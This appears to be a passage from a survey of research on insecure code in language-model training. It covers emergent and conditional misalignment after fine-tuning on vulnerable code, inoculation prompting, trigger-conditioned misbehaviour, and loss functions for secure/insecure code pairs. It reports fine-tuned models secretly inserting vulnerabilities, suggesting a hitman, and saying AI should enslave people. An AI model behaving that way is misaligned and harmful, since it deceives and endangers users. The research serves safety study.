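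A model trained with tags also has to work for people who don't supply them. Gao and colleagues found that models trained with a web domain on every page did badly without one. On a set of hard science questions, such a model scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. The researchers solved this by leaving the domains out of the last 10% of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model then matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text, although they ran each experiment only once. A drawback of using this method for code is that any teaching files in the last 10% would again appear without their label.

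A tag may be useful even if it doesn't mention vulnerabilities. Gao and colleagues tested scrambled web addresses as tags and concluded that tags help mainly by grouping texts from the same source. A repository's name could group the files of an intentionally insecure training application in the same way. But Jahanshahi and Mockus found that many copied files in The Stack v2 are recorded under the wrong repository name.

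Short requests may be another problem. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with artificial languages, models trained with metadata were worse than those trained without it at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, and about equally good with a long one. Programmers' requests are often a single sentence, so if the result carries over to code, a model trained with tags might be worse at inferring what kind of program the user wants.

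Wang and colleagues come closest to testing tags for security, though only in fine-tuning. They trained CodeLlama to fill gaps in smart contracts, then to classify contracts as secure or vulnerable, and finally to write a contract from a request and a tag marking it as one or the other. One of their vulnerable examples is a withdrawal function that sends the money before it sets the customer's balance to zero, so an attacker can withdraw again in between. The secure version sets the balance to zero before it sends the money.

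With the "security" tag set, the model wrote vulnerable contracts significantly less often than the models Wang and colleagues compared it with, and more of its contracts compiled. The tag may explain only part of the improvement, because they took the vulnerable contracts from vulnerability-detection datasets and the secure ones from repositories devoted to security. The tag therefore also indicates where a contract came from, and the model may have learned the general style of careful developers along with the difference between a flaw and its repair. The tags record whether a contract is vulnerable but not whether its author intended the flaw, so the experiment gives no separate result for contracts written to teach.

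## Insecure code requested for teaching and its effects beyond coding

Unlike the experiment with tagged smart contracts, a well-known series of fine-tuning experiments varied the purpose of insecure code. Researchers kept the code the same and changed only the request, so that the user either asked for vulnerable code for a class or asked for ordinary help and got flawed code anyway. Most of these experiments measured whether the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The stated purpose greatly affected those answers but made little difference in a test of the models' code.

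### The same code for two kinds of user

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The users asked for ordinary help and never mentioned security, but every answer was code with an undisclosed vulnerability. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function also gives everyone with an account on the computer permission to change the copy. The code came from another language model, Anthropic's Claude, rather than from teaching repositories.

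After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar tasks it had not seen before, which the original model had rarely done. The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one of its answers suggested hiring a hitman.

Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open questions of this kind many times and had an unmodified GPT-4o score the answers. About 20% were misaligned, meaning here that they conflicted with basic human values, for example by recommending violence or declaring that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. With the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

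The 20% rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 other questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the 6,000 answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. A model fine-tuned on this educational set gave almost no misaligned answers to the original questions, and neither did a model fine-tuned on secure code. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intention that the answers imply. An assistant appears malicious when it secretly adds a flaw to a stranger's program, but not when it gives a teacher an exercise.

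An anonymous referee objected to this explanation in the article's published *Peer Review File*. The referee thought that the classroom wording might simply be a strong, harmless cue that overrides whatever the model would otherwise generalise from the code, without perceived deception playing any role. The referee also suspected that words such as "exploit" and "payload" in the code might cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues could easily answer the second point, because both sets contain the same code. The requests must therefore account for the difference, but it is still unclear which explanation is right.

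### Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests

Programmers have more reason to care whether a model trained on the educational set also writes insecure code for people who don't want it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in an appendix to *Inoculation Prompting*, using 100 programming requests kept out of the training data, mostly for web applications in Python. GPT-4o rated how insecure each answer was. Although the teaching purpose had removed the harmful opinions, the models trained on the educational set wrote insecure code at rates similar to those of the models trained on examples with unsuspecting users.

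This appears to be the most direct measurement so far of how often a model suggests insecure code after training on code that was openly requested as insecure. It matches the conclusion of the AI auditing agent that examined a model trained on 6,000 answers of this kind. The measurement is still rough, because Tan and colleagues call the rates similar without reporting them, and their judge's instructions encouraged it to flag doubtful cases. They also did not attack the programs or run a static analyser on them. The test requests resembled the training tasks, so the rate in everyday programming could be much lower.

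The result does not show that labels are useless in a mixed corpus. In the educational set, every request asks for insecure code and every answer supplies it. Consider two rules that a model might learn from this:

- write insecure code when the user asks for it;
- always write insecure code.

Both rules predict the training answers equally well, so nothing in the data favours the first. A public corpus also contains sound code without the label, which does favour the first rule.

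Another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that this contrast matters. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure answers to requests that contained an unusual marker and 6,000 secure answers to requests without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers when it was not. This result concerns its answers to general questions, not its code. An experiment much closer to the situation in a training corpus would mix classroom requests with ordinary ones in the same way, then count the vulnerabilities in the model's answers to the ordinary ones.

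### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues think the educational requests worked as a kind of inoculation prompting. In this method, developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model tends to show less of the behaviour than it would after training on the same examples without the instruction.

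In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. They argue that the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

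Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with the insecure code removed nearly all of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. An instruction stating that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similar one that mentioned code and not errors did not, so the content of the instruction matters.

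Without the instruction, the inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code, though to a lesser degree on general programming exercises. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described malice and not insecure code. That is reasonable for the "evil assistant" instruction, but it can't explain the educational set, whose requests asked for vulnerabilities outright. By the logic of the Spanish experiment, those requests should have made insecure code less of a general habit. Perhaps GPT-4.1 would normally have answered such requests with comments and warnings, so it still had to learn to write vulnerable code without them. Tan and colleagues did not test this.

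### Questions that resemble the training data

Tan and colleagues found that a model trained on the educational set gave a few misaligned answers when its instructions included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model gave none with the same sentence.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured this effect more thoroughly in *Conditional misalignment*. They added wording to the eight questions like that of the educational requests, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and wanted the answer for legitimate purposes only. The added text also stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording, averaged over seven training runs, and close to 0% of the time without it. For models trained on secure code, the rate was close to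 zero either way.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o than in GPT-4.1, with 0.3% misaligned answers under the classroom wording. In GPT-4.1, it varied by question. A later set of runs averaged 8.0% misaligned answers, but the rate was 30.4% for a question about gender roles, and several other questions contributed very little to the average.

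Neither explanation of the educational control fits this result well. If the classroom wording were only a reassuring cue, adding it to a question should not make the answers worse. If a legitimate purpose removed all appearance of malice from the training answers, there should be no malice for the wording to bring back. It seems more likely that the model learned some of the association between insecure code and bad behaviour, and tied it to the setting in which the code appeared. This is roughly what the argument for labels implies. But although the label confined the behaviour to that setting, the harmful answers there still concerned topics unrelated to programming.

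These percentages say nothing about insecure suggestions, since Dubiński and colleagues left answers that contained code out of this count.

### Answers that the model wrote itself

Conditional misalignment almost disappeared when the training answers came from the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own vulnerable programs for the educational tasks and used other language models to check that each contained a flaw. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either these programs or Claude's, with and without the teaching purpose in the request. They ran the experiment twice, getting GPT-4.1 to write the programs in a slightly different way each time. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to questions with the classroom wording.

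| Requests in training | Author of the insecure code | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Claude | 64.1% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary | GPT-4.1 | 44.5% | 29.0% |
| For teaching | Claude | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| For teaching | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.05% |

A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already gave its own programs a high probability after a request for vulnerable teaching code, so the loss on them started low and training had little to change. The same programs would have been improbable after an ordinary request, which may be why they still caused a good deal of misalignment when paired with ordinary requests in training.

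The exact rates are not very stable. Claude's code with ordinary requests led to a rate of 64.1% in one version and 43.9% in the other, although the two sets differed mainly in how many of the tasks they included (about 4,500 and 5,900). The contrast between the last two rows is more dependable because it appeared both times.

For a public corpus, the rows with Claude's code are probably the better guide. People wrote WebGoat and the CTF challenges, so a model trained on them learns from text it did not produce. The near-zero result is more relevant to companies that have a model generate insecure examples for its own later training. That result may also be specific to GPT-4.1. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to state obvious falsehoods, and training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably help.

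### Insecure code diluted with harmless chat

Most of the experiments so far have used insecure code without mixing in other data. A referee of the Nature article remarked that in practice only a small part of a dataset is likely to be unsafe, and that Betley and colleagues had not tested such a dataset. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure.

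Dubiński and colleagues found that this reassuring figure depends on how the questions are asked. They mixed the original insecure answers, written for unsuspecting users, with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When they told the model to put its answer inside a Python string, which made the prompt look more like a programming task, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even when 5% of the examples were insecure.

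Training on harmless data afterwards was more effective. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction, and almost none were without it.

In both experiments, the harmless data was conversation, so the only programs in the fine-tuning set were insecure ones. In a code corpus, teaching projects are mixed mainly with other code. The closest parallel in the study is an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes where every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. However, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

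The recipe results suggest that a model can confine bad examples to a context even when good examples of the same kind surround them, but that the context it learns may be wider than intended, including a fishing trip as well as fish recipes. If code works the same way, a model that had learned to associate flaws with security lessons might also write flawed code for someone building a real login page for a school. Nobody appears to have tested this.

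It is also uncertain whether any of these results apply to pretraining. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so assistant training is not required. But they fine-tuned it on requests and answers. A file in a teaching repository does not answer a request, and its author has no user to deceive. If an assistant's implied intention causes the misalignment, such a file might cause less of it, with or without a label, though it could still teach a model to write the flaw.

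### Warnings placed after the code

In the educational set, the purpose comes before the code. *Emergent (Mis)Alignment*, by Naik, Rao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tested explanations in the answer itself. Every request asked for insecure code, and the researchers fine-tuned an Amazon code model separately on each of four kinds of answer: secure code, secure code with an educational explanation, insecure code, and insecure code with an explanation and a safety warning. Each set had about 3,000 examples covering 47 CWE types.

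On tests of how safely models handle harmful requests, the model trained on insecure code with warnings often did worse than the one trained on insecure code alone. It was also the easiest of the four models to trick into bypassing its safeguards. Naik and colleagues suggest that a warning after unsafe content may confuse either the trained model or the language model that scored its answers.

Such warnings are also likely to have little effect because they come after the code they criticise. A model predicts text only from what precedes it, so a warning that follows a flawed query can't change how the model predicts the query. It can only teach the model to add a warning after writing the flaw. The same applies to a comment below a vulnerable function, or to a tutorial that shows the insecure version first and criticises it in the next paragraph.

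Training on secure answers cut the number of vulnerabilities by about 75% compared with the original model, with or without explanations. Those answers left out a flaw that the user had requested, so the result shows how well a model can learn to resist such requests but is weak evidence about ordinary ones. Explaining the secure code did help the model keep its general ability to follow instructions.

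The study is small. It used one model and trained it for only two passes through the data, and nobody systematically checked the automatic scores by hand. It doesn't contradict the educational control of Betley and colleagues, because it had no unsuspecting users. The two studies also put the explanation in different places and used different comparisons.

### Larger models and longer training

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on the same kinds of secure and insecure code. They had each model finish 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions. They counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did, because any narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

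Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which have 671 billion and 235 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three other models showed it in one of the two. Larger models were generally more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had higher rates than OpenAI's smaller models. However, 13 models is a small sample for a correlation, and Schreiber and Goldstein had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

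Training length also affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps, and its misalignment grew sharply afterwards. They conclude that overtraining causes emergent misalignment and that developers can avoid it by stopping early.

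Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about stopping early. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the copies trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the task. The newer study covers more models, but its test is lenient, since a real difference may not be statistically significant. Early stopping may also hide some of the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, though the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code.

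These models had learned 93% of their task, which was writing insecure code. Stopping training at that point is a good tradeoff for a developer worried about harmful opinions. But it does almost nothing to protect a programmer who asks the model for a database query, because the model learns to write vulnerabilities before it becomes misaligned.

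## Training on pairs of insecure and secure code

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models learned to write insecure code because training rewarded them for predicting it. Training can also use insecure code as an example of what to avoid, if the data includes a secure version of the same program. Researchers have built several fine-tuning methods on such pairs, and some of these methods make a model's code much safer. What a model learns from a pair depends on the training objective, especially on how it uses the insecure version.

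### Predicting both halves

The simplest objective treats both halves as ordinary text. Suppose a training set contains many database lookups in pairs, one built by joining strings and one with a parameter. Both follow the same request, and neither has a label. If the model writes the secure version with probability p, its average loss at the point where the two versions diverge is:

loss = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

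The loss is smallest at p = ½, so training pulls the model towards writing the secure version half the time. A model that writes it 30% of the time can lower its loss from 0.78 to 0.69 by improving to 50%. A model that writes it 95% of the time can lower its loss from 1.52 to 0.69 by falling to 50%, which makes its code less secure.

The pairs also pull harder on the more careful model. In log-odds, the scale on which a model computes its probabilities, the slope of the loss is p − ½, where p is the model's probability of writing the secure version. The slope is −0.20 for the model at 30% and 0.45 for the model at 95%.

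A label before each half of a pair could help a model keep secure and insecure code apart. He and Vechev (2023) ran a small test of this in *Large Language Models for Code*, using 803 pairs in Python and C/C++ from GitHub commits that fixed a vulnerability. They put a comment before each program stating that the following code was secure or vulnerable, then fine-tuned all 2.7 billion parameters of CodeGen, an open model, on the result. Afterwards the comment still did not control the security of the model's code, and the model could no longer write working programs. This is the nearest published test of plain prediction on pairs, but it is hard to interpret because fine-tuning the whole model on about 1,400 programs evidently damaged it too badly to show whether the labels could work.

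### Predicting only the secure half

The obvious remedy is to leave the insecure half out of the loss. Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, did this with the following objective:

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | h)

Here xₜ is token t of the secure program, and h is everything that comes before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the token is new or changed compared with the insecure program, and 0 if both programs share it. The model therefore learns to predict only the new or changed tokens, but the method still needs the insecure program to identify them.

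Language models had written the insecure programs on request in an earlier project, and CodeQL confirmed a flaw in each of the 2,042 programs. GPT-4 then tried to repair them, with CodeQL's report and a hint about the usual fix in its prompt. CodeQL found no remaining flaw in 1,776 of them. In a trial on five types of flaw, GPT-4 repaired 84% of programs when given both the report and the hint, 63% with only the report, and 43% with neither.

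Hajipour and colleagues noticed that many repairs need an extra import, a line at the top of a file that loads a ready-made function. For instance, a Python program may have to import the `escape` function to stop a visitor's text from running as code on a web page. A coding assistant usually continues a file that already has its imports, so it can't easily use a function that the programmer didn't load. HexaCoder therefore has the model extend the list of imports before writing the rest of the program.

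With both parts in place, CodeGen 2B wrote 65 vulnerable programs on the CodeLMSec test, down from 456. The share of HumanEval problems it could solve within ten attempts hardly changed (22.4% before and 21.7% after). DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a larger and newer model with 16 billion parameters, wrote 117 vulnerable programs, down from 522.

These figures combine the effects of training and the import step. Hajipour and colleagues separated these effects for the smallest model, CodeGen 350M, and also tried the import step on SVEN, an earlier method by He and Vechev. The table gives the number of vulnerable Python programs.

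| | Imports left as they were | Model extends the imports first |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 281 | 291 |
| SVEN | 258 | 199 |
| HexaCoder | 174 | 81 |

Training alone cut the number of vulnerable programs by 38%. The import step didn't help the original model, but it roughly halved the number of vulnerable programs that remained after training, probably because the model had by then learned which imports go with secure code. The pairs used for SVEN often lacked import lines, which would explain why SVEN gained less from the step.

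CodeLMSec is a favourable test for HexaCoder because its prompts came from the same earlier project as the insecure programs, although Hajipour and colleagues removed any program that closely matched a prompt. On the older scenarios by Pearce and colleagues, the number of vulnerable programs from CodeGen 2B still fell by 74%, from 220 to 58. It is unclear whether the mask was necessary, since there was no comparison with a model trained on every token of the secure programs.

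### Penalising the insecure half

An objective can also push the model away from the insecure half. SVEN was the first method to do this for code security. It leaves the model itself unchanged and trains two prefixes, short series of numbers that go in front of a request and steer what follows. One prefix is for secure code and the other for insecure code. The loss has three parts:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

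L_LM = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | h, c)

L_CT = −Σₜ mₜ · log [p(xₜ | h, c) / (p(xₜ | h, c) + p(xₜ | h, ¬c))]

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL(p(x | h, c) ‖ p(x | h))

The letter c stands for the program's property, secure or insecure, and ¬c for the opposite. The mask mₜ again marks the code that the fix changed, and the weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between the parts.

L_LM trains each prefix to predict its own kind of code. L_CT compares the probabilities that the same token has with each prefix. If a token of the repair has a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the insecure one, the secure prefix's share of the total is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If the probability is 0.6 with both, the share is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. L_KL applies only to code that the fix left unchanged. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, to keep the model's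 ordinary code generation close to what it was.

Under this objective, the model learns to predict insecure code only when the insecure prefix is present, and developers can discard that prefix after training. On 18 scenarios covering nine types of flaw, CodeGen 2.7B wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the insecure one. The secure prefix lowered the share of HumanEval problems the model solved on the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%.

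SVEN looks much weaker on a broader test. Results on its own scenarios imply that it removed about four fifths of the insecure output, but when Hajipour and colleagues ran it on CodeLMSec, the number of vulnerable programs from the same model fell only from 456 to 368 (19%). They were comparing SVEN with their own method, and CodeLMSec includes flaws that SVEN's pairs did not cover, but a security score on one set of scenarios is still clearly weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

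SafeCoder, the successor to SVEN, trains the model itself. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, give an example in which the request is for a function that generates an RSA key. The secure answer uses 2,048 bits and the insecure answer 1,024, and the two are otherwise identical. SafeCoder applies a separate loss to each:

L_sec = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(oₜ | h, i)

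L_vul = −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − p(oₜ | h, i))

Here i is the request and oₜ is a token of the answer. L_sec is the same as HexaCoder's loss. L_vul, called an unlikelihood loss, is high when the model assigns a high probability to an insecure token. If the model gives `1024` a probability of 0.8 at that point, the loss is 1.61, and if the probability is 0.1, the loss is 0.11.

He, Vero and colleagues combined SVEN's pairs with 465 new ones, then mixed them with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers to preserve the model's other abilities. They fine-tuned six open models with and without the security pairs. On 60 scenarios, the models wrote secure code 59–70% of the time when trained without the pairs and 89–93% when trained with them.

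They say the improvement came with almost no loss of programming ability. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell in all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points, but scores on MBPP, another programming test, did not fall consistently.

### What the insecure half adds

To find out whether the insecure half of each pair helps, researchers have to train the same model without it. He, Vero and colleagues came close to this by training StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 without L_vul. They also tried both losses without the masks. The table shows how often each model wrote secure code.

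| Fine-tuning | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| With the secure halves | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| With both halves | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| With both halves, no masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |

Penalising the insecure halves of the pairs added 5.1 points for StarCoder-1B and 11.9 for Phi-2. Training on the secure halves alone gave more than four fifths of the total gain for StarCoder-1B, but less than half for Phi-2. It is unclear why the two models differ so much. He, Vero and colleagues do not report how much the results of this comparison varied across repeated runs, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

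This is the clearest evidence that training on both insecure and secure code can make a model safer than training on secure code alone, but it applies only when the training objective penalises the insecure code. It probably understates how much the insecure half of each pair contributes, because the run without L_vul still used those halves to compute the masks.

The masks mattered at least as much as the penalty. About 91% of the tokens in an average pair are shared by both halves. Without masks, L_sec rewards the model for predicting these tokens while L_vul penalises it for doing so. At any token before the first difference, the two losses add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is again smallest at p = ½. This would discourage the model from assigning more than 50% probability to `return` or a closing bracket. The models without masks did perhaps better than this would lead one to expect.

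SafeCoder's improvements were also mostly limited to the types of flaw in its training pairs. On other types, the share of secure code rose by about ten points for Mistral-7B, barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and fell by four points for StarCoder-1B. SVEN, by He and Vechev, did better on flaws missing from its training pairs, raising the secure share from 53% to 77% on four types and from 49% to 57% on another thirteen. On this evidence, models mostly learn particular repairs from the pairs, and developers can't count on this training to make a model's code more secure in general.

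### Preferring the secure half

Most of the newer methods use preference training, which gives the model two answers to the same request and rewards it for making the better one more probable than the worse one. One widely used objective, SimPO, has this loss:

L = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻ | x) − γ)

The request is x, the secure answer is y⁺ and the insecure answer is y⁻. Dividing by the number of tokens, |y⁺| or |y⁻|, keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because of their length. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the difference in scores counts, and γ is the margin by which the secure answer should score higher.

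This loss depends only on how probable the secure answer is relative to the insecure one, so it can improve even when both become less probable. Suppose a typical token of the secure answer has a probability of 61% before training, and a typical token of the insecure answer has 67%. If training lowers these to 22% and 9%, the loss improves because the secure answer is now the more probable of the two. But the model is also much less likely to write the secure answer than before, and the loss does not control what it writes instead.

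In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) applied SimPO to pairs of insecure and secure code written by language models, because they consider real vulnerable code too scarce. They also compared SimPO with three related preference losses. They had to mix in ordinary programming examples, because with too few the model's general programming ability collapsed. They did not train a model on the secure code alone, so their results can't show how much the insecure code contributed.

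Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, found SimPO ineffective for this purpose. They blame the fact that the two halves of a pair are nearly identical, so that the few tokens that matter get lost among the rest. ProSec relies on the same loss, so the disagreement may come from the pairs themselves or from the ordinary examples that Xu and colleagues added. The alternative that Saqib and colleagues propose, localized preference optimization (LPO), brings the masks back:

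L = −[log σ(Δ − γ) + α · Σₜ (1 − m⁺ₜ) · log p(y⁺ₜ | h)]

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) · Σₜ m⁺ₜ · log p(y⁺ₜ | h) − (β/|y⁻|) · Σₜ m⁻ₜ · log p(y⁻ₜ | h)

The masks m⁺ and m⁻ mark the tokens where the secure and insecure answers differ, and Δ compares the answers on those tokens only. The term weighted by α trains ordinary prediction of the remaining tokens in the secure answer. Saqib and colleagues added it because models trained on the comparison alone tended to write incoherent or unparseable code. An analyser may find no flaw in such code, so the code can be mistaken for secure.

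Before this stage, the model learns to write an explanation of the possible flaw and its fix, followed by the secure program. Because the explanation comes before the code, it can influence how the model writes the code, unlike the warnings that Naik and colleagues placed after their insecure answers. Saqib and colleagues report that this first stage alone improved security considerably, and that LPO, the stage in which the model learns from the insecure halves, reduced security issues further. They report reductions of 19–40% across four security tests and gains of 3–10% on two tests of general programming. This again suggests that the insecure half helps, but LPO also adds training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the insecure half.

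*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX, a method that uses insecure code differently. It trains a separate model as a judge, using datasets made for training vulnerability detectors. It also turns known vulnerable functions into realistic requests designed to elicit the same mistake. The code model answers these requests, and the judge's assessment forms part of its reward. The code model learns from its own programs rather than by imitating the labelled insecure examples, which only the judge is trained on. Its security therefore depends on how good the judge is.

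### Faults in the pairs

All these methods except SecCoderX assume that the two halves of a pair differ only by the repair of a vulnerability, but in pairs from real projects this is often untrue. He and Vechev examined three public collections of security fixes. One collection, whose commits were chosen by keyword, listed the renaming of a licence folder as the repair of a path traversal, apparently because the commit message contained "path" and "fix". In other commits, the programmer had repaired a real flaw but also tidied up unrelated code. Some repairs used a function that exists only in one project, such as the network tool tcpdump, so a model could not apply them elsewhere.

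The masks make such mistakes worse because they concentrate the training on whatever changed. From the changed folder name, the model would learn that one harmless word is insecure and another secure. He and Vechev therefore checked the commits by hand and kept only 803 pairs. When they trained SVEN on all 15,207 pairs from the same commits, about 19 times as many, it did worse on both security and correctness.

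Checking by hand is slow, so He, Vero and colleagues automated it for SafeCoder. They searched 145 million commits for likely security fixes that changed at most two files and 40 lines, and found about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on the project before and after each commit, and kept a commit only if the flaw had disappeared. CodeQL could not analyse most projects, usually because a library was missing. They confirmed 1,211 fixes this way, and after balancing and cleaning the data, 465 pairs remained.

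The check applies to the whole commit, but the pairs are single functions. If a programmer repaired one function and renamed a variable in another, both would count as vulnerable before the commit and secure after it. The 40-line limit makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Coverage is also limited. Hajipour and colleagues found only 13 C or C++ examples of writing beyond the end of a block of memory, one of the most dangerous flaws in those languages.

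Language models can write pairs in large numbers. Saqib and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 9,987 pairs covering 431 types of weakness. At first, 37.4% of the supposedly secure examples contained a security issue. GPT-4o then revised them using reports from CodeQL and Bandit, which reduced the figure to 12.7% after one round. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the code became so overengineered that models trained on it were worse at programming. A single round was therefore the better compromise.

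Synthetic pairs can also contain unrelated changes. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) built 180 pairs with a language model and filtered them by hand, for testing models rather than training them. In their printed example, a function totals an online order without checking the quantities, so a customer could enter a negative number and pay less. The secure version adds the check, but it also limits each discount to the price of the product, which makes no difference at the prices in the program. It also accepts a quantity of zero, although quantities must be positive according to its error message. If someone used this pair for training, a mask would mark the limit on discounts as part of the security fix.

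Another risk is that the model learns one analyser's rules instead of security. HexaCoder used CodeQL to confirm that programs were insecure, help repair them, check the repairs and evaluate the trained model. CodeQL therefore had four roles, compared with Semgrep's two in the cleaning experiment of Improta and colleagues. He and Vechev also found that one of CodeQL's official rules missed a real flaw and another raised a false alarm, and CodeQL's developers confirmed both errors. Li (2025) uses both CodeQL and SonarQube to check synthetic examples for Secure-Instruct. Two analysers catch more flaws than one, but a model can still learn to satisfy both analysers' rules instead of learning security.

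### Secure programs that do not work

Most of these studies measure security and correctness on different tasks. SVEN and SafeCoder were scored for security on programs that compile, whether or not the programs did what was requested. HumanEval measured correctness on short exercises in which security hardly matters. A model that answered every risky request with a harmless but useless program could score well on both.

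*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) instead uses Secure-Pass@k, which counts a program only if it passes all its tests and contains no vulnerability. *Toward Secure Code Generation* supplies 255 Python tasks for this kind of evaluation, each with an insecure version, a secure version and tests that run the code. The SecCoderX paper argues that existing methods often improve security but make models substantially less useful. The small losses on HumanEval reported for SVEN and SafeCoder don't contradict this, because they come from tasks where security training should have little effect on the model's output.

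### Pairs in teaching repositories

The insecure code in the HexaCoder and LPO training pairs is, in a sense, intentionally insecure, because researchers asked language models to write the flaws. These experiments show that such code can be useful in training when each example is paired with its repaired version and the objective never rewards the model for predicting the flaw.

Teaching repositories often contain pairs of insecure and secure code, such as a "vulnerable" and a "fixed" file for each lesson. Their labels may be more accurate than those of ordinary commits, since the author knows where the flaw is. But in pretraining, the two files are normally separate pieces of text, and the model learns to predict both. Near-duplicate removal may also have discarded one of them.

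Under plain prediction, the fixed file has much less influence than one might expect. In the invented corpus from the discussion of labels, adding 100 unrecognised teaching examples to 1,000 ordinary uses raised the unsafe share from 5% to 13.6%. Adding the 100 repaired versions as well brings the share to 150 in 1,200, or 12.5%, which undoes only about an eighth of the increase. Adding only the repaired versions would lower the share from 5% to 4.5%. Adding the pairs would lower the unsafe share only if more than half of the ordinary uses were already unsafe. For example, if 700 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the share would fall from 70% to 66.7%.

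Pairs in a single file have a different effect, because the model can use the first version to predict the second. If the flawed version comes first, the model learns to follow a flawed function with a secure one, which may make it better at repairing code. But when a programmer asks for a new function, there is no flawed version to repair, and the prompt is more like the point in the file just before the flawed version.

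Developers could instead extract the pairs and fine-tune on them with one of the objectives above, but the labels that make teaching code easy to recognise would then interfere with training. A token-by-token comparison of two functions from the Juliet test suite would mark the words `bad` and `good` in their names, and any comment that appears in only one of them, as part of the security fix, so the model might learn to call its functions `good`.

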